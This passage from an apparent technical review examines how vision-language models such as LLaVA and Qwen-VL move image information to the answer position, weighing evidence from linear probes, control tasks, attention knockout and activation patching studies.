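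Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, trained a linear classifier on LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden state at the last position after the last layer. They used the same prompt for training and testing, an open question about the object in the photograph. The classifier chose correctly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes 76.9% of the time, while the model's own answers reached 47.6% at best, and a classifier on the output of the CLIP encoder reached 85.2%. This suggests that most of the class information from CLIP can remain at the end of the backbone, which weighs against a strong reading of the last stage, in which the required format replaces the content of the image. The comparison is imperfect, though, because this prompt asked for the class, whereas the model doesn't need to keep the breed available to answer the anchor prompt.

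The case for a reasoning stage is also weakened because the breed is irrelevant to the anchor question. The model only has to recognise an animal to answer "yes". When accuracy under the 1/0 format rises between layers 12 and 15, the hidden states under the two formats have become more alike in the directions that distinguish breeds. Yu and Lee hypothesise that this indicates the model has reached its decision. A more direct test would train a classifier on the decision itself, using pictures with and without animals under one answer format. It would then apply that classifier to the other format.

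### What the early layers may leave out

Layers 1–4 may be insensitive to prompt changes even if they are not a stage devoted to the image. The last position starts without any image content, and if little has arrived a few layers later, accuracy will still be low and a changed prompt can hardly lower it further. Yu and Lee describe the increase over the first two layers as subtle. Unless accuracy is already well above chance, a flat curve is not evidence that these layers encode the image.

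Information about the altered word must also reach the last position before it can affect the representation there. In the anchor prompt, the words "image" and "show" are followed by a full sentence about how to answer and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Early attention in text-only models favours nearby tokens, so layers 1–4 may be insensitive to those words because information about them has not yet reached the last position. *VisiPruner* (2025) proposes the opposite division of labour, in which shallow layers process image and text separately and middle layers bring task-relevant image content into the text. The pattern at the last position is compatible with both accounts. Yu and Lee call the first-layer accuracy for Qwen2-VL high. If they mean high in absolute terms, breed information must have passed directly from the image tokens to the last position, because one layer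 allows only one attention step. Testing whether the model's answer depends on image content that arrives this early requires experiments that block attention.

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, trained separate classifiers on the last position and on the averages of the image tokens, the question tokens and all tokens, in three models with 13 to 32 billion parameters. The classifiers had to predict the correct answer to yes-or-no questions about simple shapes, printed words, document pages and charts, such as whether the background is black. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. To make the test hard, they kept only questions that a smaller Qwen model had answered wrongly, which removed 78% of the examples.

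For most models and tasks, classifiers on the image tokens stayed close to 50%. This is unsurprising given the causal mask, and Kawasaki and colleagues mention the order of image and question as a possible explanation. They also note that averaging may remove local detail. Question tokens often gave the best accuracy in the early layers, but their accuracy tended to decline near the final layers. In many of the tests, the last position gave the highest accuracy overall. This order fits Zhang, Yadav and colleagues' finding that image content moves first to the question tokens and later to the last position. If LLaVA-1.5 behaves in the same way, a classifier at the last position will place the start of integration too late, and some integration may already occur in the layers that Yu and Lee assign to the image alone.

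For every model and task, the best classifier outperformed the model's own answers. This may be partly because the classifier was trained on roughly 75,000 to 100,000 labelled examples per task, whereas the model answered without any.

### Control tasks

A classifier with enough training data can succeed by memorising, even if the hidden states do not encode the property in any meaningful way. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced what has become the standard check. Their main example is a classifier that predicts a word's part of speech from its hidden state in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a part of speech at random and kept that label wherever the word occurred. Knowledge of grammar is useless here, so the classifier can do well only by recognising individual words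 and memorising their labels. They define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear classifier scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its slightly better accuracy may only reflect a greater capacity to memorise.

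Hewitt and Liang also found that accuracy can be a poor guide when comparing layers. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). They suspect the classifier was more accurate on the first layer because it makes words easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports the use of controlled baselines but argues that control tasks, which give each word a fixed random label, are artificial. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, yet in a control task it would always have the same label. The best possible solution is then to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for unknown words, so the control is not a fair counterpart to a real linguistic task.

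Yu and Lee report no control task. This matters less for their main result, because they apply the same classifier to unseen photographs under both prompts, so memorisation could not easily produce a difference between the two. The warning about comparing layers still applies, because each layer has its own classifier, and some will separate the breeds by a wider margin than others. A classifier with a wide margin can tolerate a shift that would make one with a narrow margin fail. Part of the difference in sensitivity between, say, layer 3 and layer 13 could therefore come from the classifiers. A useful baseline would be the effect of an edit unrelated to the image or the question.

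The right control depends on the shortcut one suspects. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on text-only models to predict whether patching a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting where a state came from. One control gives all states from the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states from the same position, so that knowing the position gives no advantage on the real labels over the shuffled ones. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

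### A steep curve for Qwen3-VL-8B

Wording is the obvious shortcut in a more recent probing result that seems to show a sharp transition in the middle of the backbone. Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, generated simple pictures of coloured shapes on a 4 by 4 grid, with questions of seven types, including counting, comparison and spatial relations. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhou averaged the hidden states over all positions in a layer,

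$$\bar h_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{\ell,t}$$

where $T$ is the length of the input, and trained a linear classifier to predict the type of question from this average. Chance is 14.28%. Accuracy peaked at 99.37% at layer 21 of the model's 36, counted from zero, which is a relative depth of 0.61, and stayed at about 96.5% in the last third of the model. Zhou describes the layers before the rise as perceptual and those around the peak as the place where the scene has become abstract concepts.

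The reported accuracies for the early layers are inconsistent. According to the text, accuracy stays below 40% throughout layers 0–11, but the table gives 34.05% for layers 0–5 and 58.60% for layers 6–11. In the table, the rise is more gradual than a sharp transition after layer 11, and it starts earlier.

The more serious problem is that the wording of a question reveals its type. Zhou generated the questions from a separate family of templates for each type. Counting questions contain "how many", comparisons use "more" to compare one thing with another, spatial questions contain phrases such as "to the left of", and pattern questions ask which colour should fill a gap. A person could sort most of them correctly without looking at a picture. The average includes the question tokens, so the classifier had access to this wording. Pattern questions can also be identified from the picture, since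 only their scenes contain a panel of coloured tiles.

If the words are present from the start, averaging across positions might explain the low accuracy in the early layers. The image may fill hundreds of positions while the question has perhaps a dozen words, so the words contribute only a small part of the average. The average would become easier to classify as the question tokens, and the few tokens after them, build up a stronger representation of the question type. The curve would then track how the backbone processes a sentence and provide little evidence about vision.

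Zhou's only check on the classifier was to shuffle the labels, which brought accuracy down to 14.31%. This is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a random label but keeps it the same every time the word appears, so a classifier can learn it. Fully shuffled labels have no pattern to learn, so accuracy on new examples should fall to chance whatever the hidden states contain. It would have been more informative to run the model on the questions with blank images, or to train a classifier on the question's words alone.

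The peak at 0.61 falls within the range of 0.36 to 0.71 where Yu and Lee place reasoning in Qwen2-VL. But the overlap is weak support for a shared stage, because one experiment reads a dog's breed at the last position and the other reads a question's type from an average over the whole input. Classifiers at the image positions give a very different profile. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tested how well properties of diagrams can be decoded from Qwen3-VL-8B, taking the most accurate position in each layer. At the image positions, accuracy stayed close to its level at the end of the vision encoder through many layers of the backbone, with no rise comparable to the climb from 34% to 99%.

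## Blocking attention between image, question and answer

A probe can detect a dog's breed at the last position, but it doesn't show how that information got there or whether the answer depends on it. Attention knockout tests both by blocking chosen attention connections and measuring the effect on the answer.

### How attention knockout works

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the positions that would receive information, such as the question tokens, and $\mathcal{S}$ the positions that would supply it, such as the image tokens. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, a study of models that process sound as well as video, change the attention mask $M$ as follows:

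$$M^{\ell}_{i,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for all } i \in \mathcal{T},\; j \in \mathcal{S},\; \ell \in \mathcal{W}$$

Here $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of layers where the block applies. As with the causal mask, blocked connections get a weight of zero, and all others stay open. The effect is the relative change in the probability of the answer,

$$\Delta p = \frac{p_{\text{knockout}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}}$$

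so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as −25%.

Blocking attention at a single layer may have little effect, because the same information can still be transferred at the next layer. Most studies therefore block several neighbouring layers at once and slide this window through the model. With a window of nine layers, the value plotted at layer 10 comes from blocking layers 6 to 14, so a single curve shows only roughly where a transfer happens.

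Blocking also has a side effect. Attention weights at a position add up to 1, so when some become zero the others grow. If $a_{i,j}$ is the original weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, each remaining weight in the first blocked layer becomes

$$a'_{i,j} = \frac{a_{i,j}}{1 - \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} a_{i,s}}$$

Blocking attention to the image increases the weight on everything else, by a factor of 1.25 if the image had 20% of the attention and by a factor of ten if it had 90%. Part of a large drop can therefore come from this rescaling rather than from the missing content.

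### From the image to the question, then to the answer

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues took the method from research on how text-only models recall facts and applied it to four LLaVA models, with a window of nine layers. They used 5,525 questions of six types from GQA, a dataset of questions about real-world photographs. Some questions offer two options ("What was used to make the door, wood or metal?"), while others ask where something is, what two things have in common, or whether something is present. They analyzed only questions that the models answered correctly.

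Zhang and colleagues' main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, numbered from zero. When they blocked the question tokens from attending to the image, the probability of the answer fell in two ranges of layers. The first drop, around layers 0–4, averaged about 60%. The second, around layer 10, averaged about 21% for four of the question types and was smaller for the two types that involve comparison or logic. Blocking the last position from attending to the question lowered the probability mainly in the middle layers, by up to about 30% for questions about attributes. Blocking the last position from attending to the image had almost no effect, except for a slight drop on questions about location.

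GQA marks the objects in each photograph with boxes, so Zhang and colleagues could block the patches showing objects named in the question separately from the other patches. Blocking the other patches accounted for most of the first drop, and blocking the named objects accounted for most of the second. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the whole image, then specific information about the objects the question names.

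The order of the two transfers is better supported than this description of their content. A knockout shows which patches matter, but not what information they supply. CLIP has already mixed information between patches, so a patch outside an object's box may still carry something about the object. A few patches have unusually long vectors and may hold information about the whole image, but when Zhang and colleagues excluded them (3.3 of 576 on average), the results stayed much the same.

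Overlapping windows could also blur one transfer into another. For example, windows centred on layers 4 and 10 share layers 6 to 8. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on one question type with window sizes from 1 to 15 layers. Both drops appeared at every size, though they gradually merged as the window grew.

The first transfer varies more between models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model that Yu and Lee probed, the first drop is much smaller. LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA-3-8B seems to have only one drop, and the two steps appear only when the patches are separated by relevance. A division between general and specific intake fits all four models, but the 60% figure is not typical.

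Processing within the question takes several steps. For questions about attributes and categories, the second transfer carries much more image content to the correct option than to the wrong one. The options also take in information from the rest of the question before the last position reads them. Blocking attention from the last position to the correct option lowers the probability of the correct answer, while blocking attention to the wrong option raises it. When the options come in the middle of the question, as in "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", blocking attention to the correct one has little effect, probably because that option can't attend to the words after it.

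Zhang and colleagues also gave Vicuna-13B, the text model from which LLaVA-1.5-13B was developed, detailed written captions in place of the photographs. The question again influenced the last position mainly in the middle layers, so this step probably existed before the model learned to process images. But the captions also influenced the last position directly in the lower layers, where images have almost no direct effect. The passage of image information through the question text is therefore not just Vicuna's way of handling anything that comes before a question.

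### Lower-case answers before capitals

Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last position of LLaVA-1.5-13B to see when the answer forms. Around the middle layers, the probability of the correct word in lower case, such as "wood", rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question type, then fell back almost to zero. The probability of the capitalised form, "Wood", began to rise only after about layer 20, and this form became the output.

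This result supports the idea that output preparation is a separate stage. The answer means the same in both forms, so the later layers seem to change only its spelling. The change also begins at a relative depth of about 0.50, where Yu and Lee found that the last position of LLaVA-1.5-7B starts to depend on the answer token.

LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA-3-8B is an exception because its answer appears with a capital from the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this model first produces a line break, which may already signal that a capital should follow. If so, the lower-case phase depends on the format of the reply, and a model without it may still have a late stage. The logit lens can't confirm this because it detects an answer only once the hidden state resembles the output vector for that word.

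### Reading the object directly

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about the last position. They first located object information in the input of LLaVA-1.5. In photographs where an object filled about 2–4% of the area, they replaced the object's image tokens with an average image token before the first backbone layer, then counted how often a correct answer became wrong.

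Removing only the tokens that covered the object, about 13 on average, led the model to answer 33% of open questions, such as "What is on the bed?", incorrectly. Removing the adjacent tokens as well, about 33 in total, raised the figure to 87%. The model also stopped mentioning the object in 72% of descriptions. Removing 40 random tokens had almost no effect. Object information therefore stays close to the object's place in the image, with some of it in neighbouring patches.

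Neo and colleagues then used the logit lens on the image tokens. At the best layer for each photograph, 23.7% of the tokens covering a large object decoded to its correct name. That layer was at an average relative depth of about 0.78. This is surprising because LLaVA is never trained to predict a word at an image token. The late layers evidently make these tokens more word-like, but by then few layers remain in which the last position could use the result. The pattern was weaker in Qwen2-VL-2B, where only 6.5% of tokens decoded to the correct name.

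For the knockout test, they wrote 100 questions about objects and started each reply with "It is a", so that the next word should name the object. They blocked attention from the last position to the image over windows of about ten layers. The table shows the fraction of the original performance that remained, where 1.00 means no loss.

| Image tokens hidden from the last position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All layers |
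|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object and adjacent tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All other image tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Neo and colleagues infer that information about the object moves directly from its image tokens to the last position in the middle and late layers. The table supports this for some of the questions. When the last position could not attend to the object in any layer, the model still kept 67% of its performance, so in most cases the object's identity must have reached the last position through other positions. Neo and colleagues did not block attention from the question to the image, so the relative importance of the direct route and the route through the question remains unknown.

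The same row suggests that layers compensate for one another. Blocking layers 1–10, 11–20 and 21–31 separately caused drops of 0.00, 0.10 and 0.11. These ranges do not overlap, and their drops add up to 0.21, but blocking all layers at once caused a drop of 0.33. If the last position cannot attend to the object in one part of the model, it can apparently recover some of the information in another. Blocking a window of nine or ten layers will therefore underestimate the effect of the direct route, though with only 100 questions the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

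Compensation may help explain why Zhang and colleagues found so little direct reading. The choice of questions is another likely reason. Many of their questions include the correct answer as an option, such as "wood", so image content can build up at that word before the last position reads it. Neo and colleagues' questions don't name the object, so no question token corresponds to it. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also found no direct route for "What is common to the bike and the dog?", which doesn't contain its answer. Patching hidden states from one image into another can test the disagreement more directly, since it shows which content a position carries.

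### Written text, captions and charts

Questions that can be answered in a word give the last position few opportunities to return to the image. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, extended the method to longer answers. They needed a different measure, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a knockout lowers each of 125 token probabilities by 5%, the product falls by 99.84%. They therefore compare the geometric means:

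$$\Delta = \frac{\hat p^{1/L} - p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}} \times 100$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p$ and $\hat p$ are its probabilities before and after the knockout. In the example, this gives −5%.

Saporita and colleagues blocked attention over windows of nine layers in LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaMA 3.2-11B-Vision. The LLaMA model receives the image through separate cross-attention layers. In all three models, most image content reached the text tokens in the early to middle layers. LLaVA again showed two steps, but the other two models showed only one, which began at the first cross-attention layers in LLaMA and in the middle of the model in Qwen. The two steps may therefore be a feature of the LLaVA family, though these models also differ in backbone, vision encoder and training.

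The task also made a difference. On TextVQA, where the model must read text in a photograph, the last position drew directly on the image after the main transfer to the text tokens. Saporita and colleagues attribute this to the fine detail needed to recognise letters. A question such as "What does the sign say?" also gives little indication of which letters the question tokens should keep, which fits the pattern for unnamed objects.

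Captions likewise depended on direct access to the image in all three models. *What's in the Image?* (2024), however, reports that a model can still produce a descriptive response when the generated tokens cannot attend to the image directly and must rely on the prompt's text tokens. The two findings are based on different measures. A model may write an adequate caption from the information in those text tokens, even though the exact wording it would otherwise have chosen becomes less likely.

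For ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, Saporita and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning. When they supplied the finished reasoning and looked only at the final answer, the flow from the image to the text tokens fell sharply. The reasoning already contained most of what the answer needed.

They also measured the effect on individual words in LLaVA's captions. Blocking the text tokens from attending to the image lowered the probability of "near" by 55%, "of" by 2% and "food" by 1%. They attribute the small drop for "food" to set phrases such as "a plate of food". This is plausible, but the last position could still attend to the image in this test, so LLaVA may have recognised the food directly.

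### Video, sound and conflicting evidence

Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that information reaches the last position through the question in models that process video with sound. They tested mainly Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, using multiple-choice questions and blocking attention over a seven-layer window. Video and sound information passed to the question tokens in the middle layers, and the combined content passed from the question to the last position in the late layers. No information passed directly from video or sound to the last position. However, when the prompt contained several separate clips and images, the information took parallel routes.

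Their results also show why attention weights are a poor substitute for knockouts. At layer 31, the last position's attention to the video rises sharply, but blocking that attention from layer 31 onward left accuracy unchanged at 42.24%. The attention went to a few tokens with extremely large vectors, which receive high attention weights without supplying useful content.

Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, found that the same model relied strongly on direct attention to the video in its final layers. They asked for captions instead of a single-letter answer, and replaced the soundtrack with an unrelated one in half of their 500 clips. Another language model scored the captions. On the mismatched clips, blocking attention from the generated tokens to the video reduced the score for visible content from about layer 15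 onwards, and by about 40% in the final layers. When the prompt asked for a description of the sounds, blocking the video in those layers improved the score by about 50%, because the model had been describing sounds that matched the picture but were not in the soundtrack.

The contrast supports the view that direct reading of the image depends on the task. A model choosing among four written options can gather the evidence at the question tokens, whereas a caption requires new content at each word. The two studies' percentages are not comparable, because one measures accuracy on a letter and the other measures the quality of a description.

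Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, give further evidence that written options collect visual content. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B to choose between a correct description of a video and a slightly altered one. For Qwen, blocking attention from the whole written prompt to the video lowered accuracy by 11.8 percentage points on spatial questions and 15.5 on causal ones. Removing the video lowered it by about 13 and 19 points, so most of the video's contribution must have passed through the prompt. The options mattered far more than the instruction to choose between them. Blocking attention from the response tokens to the video changed accuracy by less than half a point.

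The response is one of the two sentences already in the prompt, which makes this last result less surprising. Testa and colleagues blocked attention in all layers at once rather than in a sliding window, so they can identify the tokens that take in information from the video, but not the layers where this happens.

In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B an image and a text passage that supported different answers, plus an instruction about which source to use. They blocked attention in three layers at a time and measured how far the balance between the two answers shifted. It shifted strongly when the instruction tokens could not attend to the image or the text, but only marginally when the generated tokens could not attend to them.

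The tokens' position near the end of the prompt doesn't explain this, because blocking the image or text from a nearby instruction about format, such as to answer in a single word, did very little. The choice between the answers also seems to take place at the instruction tokens. At these tokens, the instructed answer scored higher under the logit lens about half the time in shallow layers, which is chance level, and over 95% of the time in deeper layers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the shallow layers collect both answers and that deeper attention layers select one. In this account, the model makes much of the decision in the middle stage, before the last position receives it.

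### Does the last position take in the image early?

Yu and Lee base their account of the first layers on what a classifier can read at the last position. The knockouts on LLaVA indicate that the important early intake of image information happens at the question tokens instead. Zhang and colleagues found that hiding the image from the last position had almost no early effect, while hiding it from the question caused the largest drop of all in LLaVA-1.5-13B.

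The results of Neo and colleagues contain one small sign that the last position takes information directly from the image in early layers. Hiding the patches outside the object from the last position in layers 1–10 reduced performance to 0.88, but hiding them in layers 5–14 had no effect, so the loss must involve layers 1–4. These patches make up most of the image, so blocking them could also distort the remaining attention weights. Hiding the object itself in layers 1–10 did not reduce performance. The answer therefore doesn't seem to require the last position to take the object's identity directly from the image this early, and that identity is what Yu and Lee's classifiers detect.

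The probe and knockout results can both be right. The breed is irrelevant to Yu and Lee's question, so information about it could reach the last position early without affecting the answer, and a knockout would not detect it. The information could also have come through the question tokens, a route that takes only two layers. Yu and Lee's first-layer result for Qwen2-VL may point to direct reading, but Saporita and colleagues found that direct reading in the related Qwen2.5-VL stood out in the final layers.

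Combining the two methods would show how information about the breed reaches the last position. Researchers could hide the image from that position in layers 1–4 and then apply Yu and Lee's classifier at layer 4. If the classifier's accuracy dropped to chance, the information had come directly from the image. If its accuracy stayed the same, the information had come through the question tokens or the tokens after them.

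## Patching hidden states from one image into another

Causal patching replaces the hidden states at some positions and, unlike attention knockout, doesn't block any attention connections. Suppose a cup is to the left of a plate in one photograph and to the right of it in another. A researcher runs the model on both with the same question, "Where is the cup in relation to the plate?", and stores the hidden states. The researcher then runs the model on the first photograph again and, at a chosen layer, overwrites the hidden states at some positions with those from the second photograph. If the answer changes from "left" to "right", the hidden states copied from the second photograph contained enough information to determine the answer.

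Both runs use the same text, so a patch can transfer only what differs between the images. The question tokens start with the same embeddings in both runs, so any later difference in their hidden states comes from the images through attention.

### The restoration score

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used this method to find out whether the last position takes image content from the image tokens (the direct route) or from the question tokens (the text-mediated route). Their restoration score compares three probabilities of the answer that is correct for the other image: $p_{\text{orig}}$ in the original run, $p_{\text{other}}$ in the run with the other image, and $p_{\text{patch}}^{\ell}$ in the original run after a patch at layer $\ell$. The score is

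$$R_\ell = \frac{p_{\text{patch}}^{\ell} - p_{\text{orig}}}{p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{orig}}}$$

If "right" has a probability of 0.02 in the original run, 0.92 in the other run and 0.47 after patching, the score is 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. The patch has moved the probability halfway to its value in the other run. Salazar and colleagues set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1.

They patched the image tokens, the question tokens and the last position separately. The rough shape of each curve follows from how the model works. Patching the image tokens in an early layer should score close to 1, because little of their information has reached later positions yet. The score should fall once that information has moved on. For the question tokens, the score should start at 0, rise as image information arrives, and fall again after that information has reached the last position. The score for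 the last position can only become high in late layers. On the text-mediated route, the three groups should therefore matter one after another. On the direct route, the image tokens should matter first and then the last position, while the curve for the question tokens stays flat.

### Three tasks and two routes

Salazar and colleagues report their main results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The model names an object in the recognition task, gives the position of one object relative to another in the relations task, and says where in the image an object is in the localization task. The synthetic images show a coloured shape above, below, left or right of the centre. In the relations task, they also show a second shape in the centre. The natural images are photographs from several datasets. For relations and localization, the second photograph in each pair is a mirror image of the first. For recognition,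 the two photographs show different objects but fit the same question, such as "What is the person holding?"

In one test, Salazar and colleagues overwrote the question tokens at every layer, so that they carried one image's content while the image tokens carried the other's. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the question tokens in three sizes of Qwen3-VL. The rest followed the image tokens.

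| Task | Images | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | natural | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations | synthetic | 98.0 | 79.5 | 100.0 |
| Relations | natural | 91.4 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| Localization | synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization | natural | 89.9 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

Recognition depends on the image tokens and relations on the question tokens, at all three sizes. Localization changes sides with the kind of image.

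The curves for single layers agree with this. In recognition, patching the image tokens had a strong effect deep into the network, while patching the question tokens had none at any layer. In relations, the effect shifted from the image tokens in the early layers to the question tokens in the middle layers, and then to the last position in the final layers. After the transfer in the middle layers, patching the image tokens no longer changed the answer. Patching three neighbouring layers at once gave the same pattern, so content spread over adjacent layers doesn't explain the flat curve for question tokens in recognition.

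A middle stage in which image information moves into the question tokens therefore describes the processing of questions about relations well. Answers to recognition questions don't depend on this transfer at any layer, at least when the model works normally. The layers where the transfer happens in LLaVA may be a stage in processing some questions, while for others it happens without affecting the answer.

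Salazar and colleagues suggest that the split within localization may come from the number of objects. A synthetic localization image contains a single shape, so the model can report where it is without using its name. In a photograph, the model must first find the named object among others. Adding a second shape to the synthetic localization images would test this explanation.

When the prompt listed the possible answers ("Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle"), patching the question tokens had a substantial effect on recognition across several layers. Accuracy was about the same as without the list, so greater difficulty doesn't explain the change. Image content can collect at the listed word that matches it, as the knockouts on multiple-choice questions had suggested. Rewording the question without changing the task left the preferred route the same.

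To approximate longer answers, Salazar and colleagues supplied the start of a reply, such as "The cup is located at the", and patched those words together with the question. The preferred routes did not change. This test covers only the one word that determines the answer, and captions may work differently.

InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern as Qwen3-VL, with lower scores for the question tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly showed it too, but its question tokens also mattered for localization in synthetic images.

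### What moves along each route

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used patching to study spatial relations, with questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" They swapped hidden states between a photograph and its mirror image. Swapping those of the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, and swapping those of the text tokens had a growing effect in later ones. Swapping only those of the words for the objects, such as "dog", changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. Information about the dog's location seems to reach the word "dog" in those layers and then move to other tokens.

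To isolate what arrives at these words, Kang and colleagues placed objects in each cell of a 4 by 4 grid. Let $\phi(o; i, j)$ be the hidden state at the word for object $o$ when the object is in cell $(i, j)$. Subtracting the average over all cells removes most of what the word means and leaves what depends on position:

$$\Delta^{(o)}(i,j) = \phi(o; i,j) - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i',j'} \phi(o; i',j')$$

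Averaging this difference over many objects gives one vector per cell, which they call a spatial ID. They then edited the hidden state of the object word for real photographs by adding the vector for one position and subtracting the vector for the opposite one. Across 11 models, this reversed the model's preference between the correct spatial answer and its opposite in a median of just under 65% of cases. Random vectors of the same length reversed it in 29.5%. The vectors therefore carry information about position, but edits of this size also cause many reversals just by disturbing the model.

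Their control experiment is less useful. They recoloured the image instead of mirroring it, and the measured effects ranged from about −20 to 20 times the normal difference. Like the restoration score, their measure divides by the difference between the two unpatched runs. Recolouring a dog hardly changes the probability of "left", so the divisor is close to zero and small fluctuations are greatly magnified. The control therefore can't establish that patching in hidden states from a recoloured image leaves spatial answers unchanged.

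In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examine in detail what the last position holds on the direct route. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of another. They then patched in the last position's hidden state from a run in which both the colours and the direction in the question were different. If the patched state carries a place, the model should name the colour at that place in the original image, whereas if it carries a colour, the model should give the other run's answer, which may not appear in the original image.

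Patches at layers 0–19 changed nothing. At layers 20–22 the patch transferred a location, and at layers 23–27, the last in the model, it transferred a colour. The last position therefore first receives information about which square is meant, and then the colour. The model seems to combine the image and the question at this position, at a relative depth of roughly 0.75 to 0.85. Yu and Lee assigned the layers from about 0.75 onwards in the same model to the required form of the answer, but for this task the model is still computing the answer in the first few of those layers.

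Salazar and colleagues classify Cui's task as recognition, because it ends with naming a colour, and Kang's as relations. On that reading, the two studies disagree about the route only because they tested different abilities. But Cui's task also involves relations, since the model must compare positions before it can name the colour.

### The text-mediated route as a fallback

Question tokens take up the object's identity, even though the recognition curve is flat. Salazar and colleagues tested this by replacing the image with random noise and overwriting the question tokens, at all layers, with their states from a run with the real image. Qwen3-VL-4B then named the right shape for every synthetic image and the right object for 81.9% of the photographs (91.7% with a black image instead of noise). When the image tokens also hold an object, however, the question tokens don't determine the answer.

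Knockouts gave a matching result. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the image tokens at all layers, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +3.6 percentage points, depending on the task and type of image. Even recognition didn't get worse, although patching had shown that it normally relies on the image tokens. They conclude that the model switches to the text-mediated route when the direct one is blocked. Text-only models also compensate for missing parts, but their performance usually drops.

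The reverse substitution works less well. In photographs, blocking the question tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 34.9 points for relations, 18.3 points for localization, and only 2.7 points for recognition. It did not lower accuracy for recognition in synthetic images.

The argument for rerouting has a gap because Salazar and colleagues did not block the special tokens, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Image content could move from the image tokens to such a marker and then to the last position without passing through any word of the question. They raise this possibility to explain why blocking the last position from the question had so little effect. The same path could also have preserved recognition when they blocked the direct route. Their patches left these markers unchanged too, so the "direct" route in the patching results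 means any route that avoids the words of the question.

One result for LLaVA-1.5-7B doesn't fit the account. On synthetic recognition, blocking attention from the last position to the image lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.5%, but blocking attention from the question tokens to the image lowered it to 24.5%, the same as without an image. Yet patching had placed recognition in LLaVA on the direct route, and the same block on the question tokens didn't hurt accuracy in Qwen3-VL or InternVL3.5. So the direct route in LLaVA doesn't work on its own. Perhaps the last position can find the object in the image tokens only if the question tokens have also attended to the image, or the block may have distorted the question tokens by raising their other attention weights.

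### Two knockout studies that disagreed

If a model can use another route when a connection is knocked out, a small drop in performance doesn't show that the model normally makes little use of that connection. A large drop is still evidence that the connection mattered.

Zhang and colleagues' near-zero result for the direct route is therefore weaker evidence than the large drops they found when they blocked the question from the image. Their questions also favour the text-mediated route. Three of their six question types list the possible answers, which in Qwen3-VL is enough to move even recognition towards the question tokens. One of those three asks about spatial relations, and another type includes localization questions about photographs, such as "In which part of the image is the dog?" Their question about what a bike and a dog have in common is harder to explain because it lists no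 options. It does require comparing two objects, as questions about relations do, but Salazar and colleagues tested no comparisons of this kind.

Neo and colleagues asked open questions about single objects, the task for which patching most clearly shows the direct route. Their model kept most of its performance when the last position could not attend to the object, which would make sense if another route could partly compensate. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route on questions from the same collection, Qwen3-VL-4B's performance did not drop. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because Salazar and colleagues accepted an answer if it ranked first among 22 object names, whereas Neo and colleagues checked whether the next token was the correct word.

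The most plausible reading of the conflict is therefore that each study is right about the questions it used. This is less certain for LLaVA-1.5, the model family both studies examined, because of the drop to 24.5%. Patching LLaVA-1.5-13B on Zhang and colleagues' questions would do more to resolve the conflict than further knockout experiments.

### Where patching can mislead

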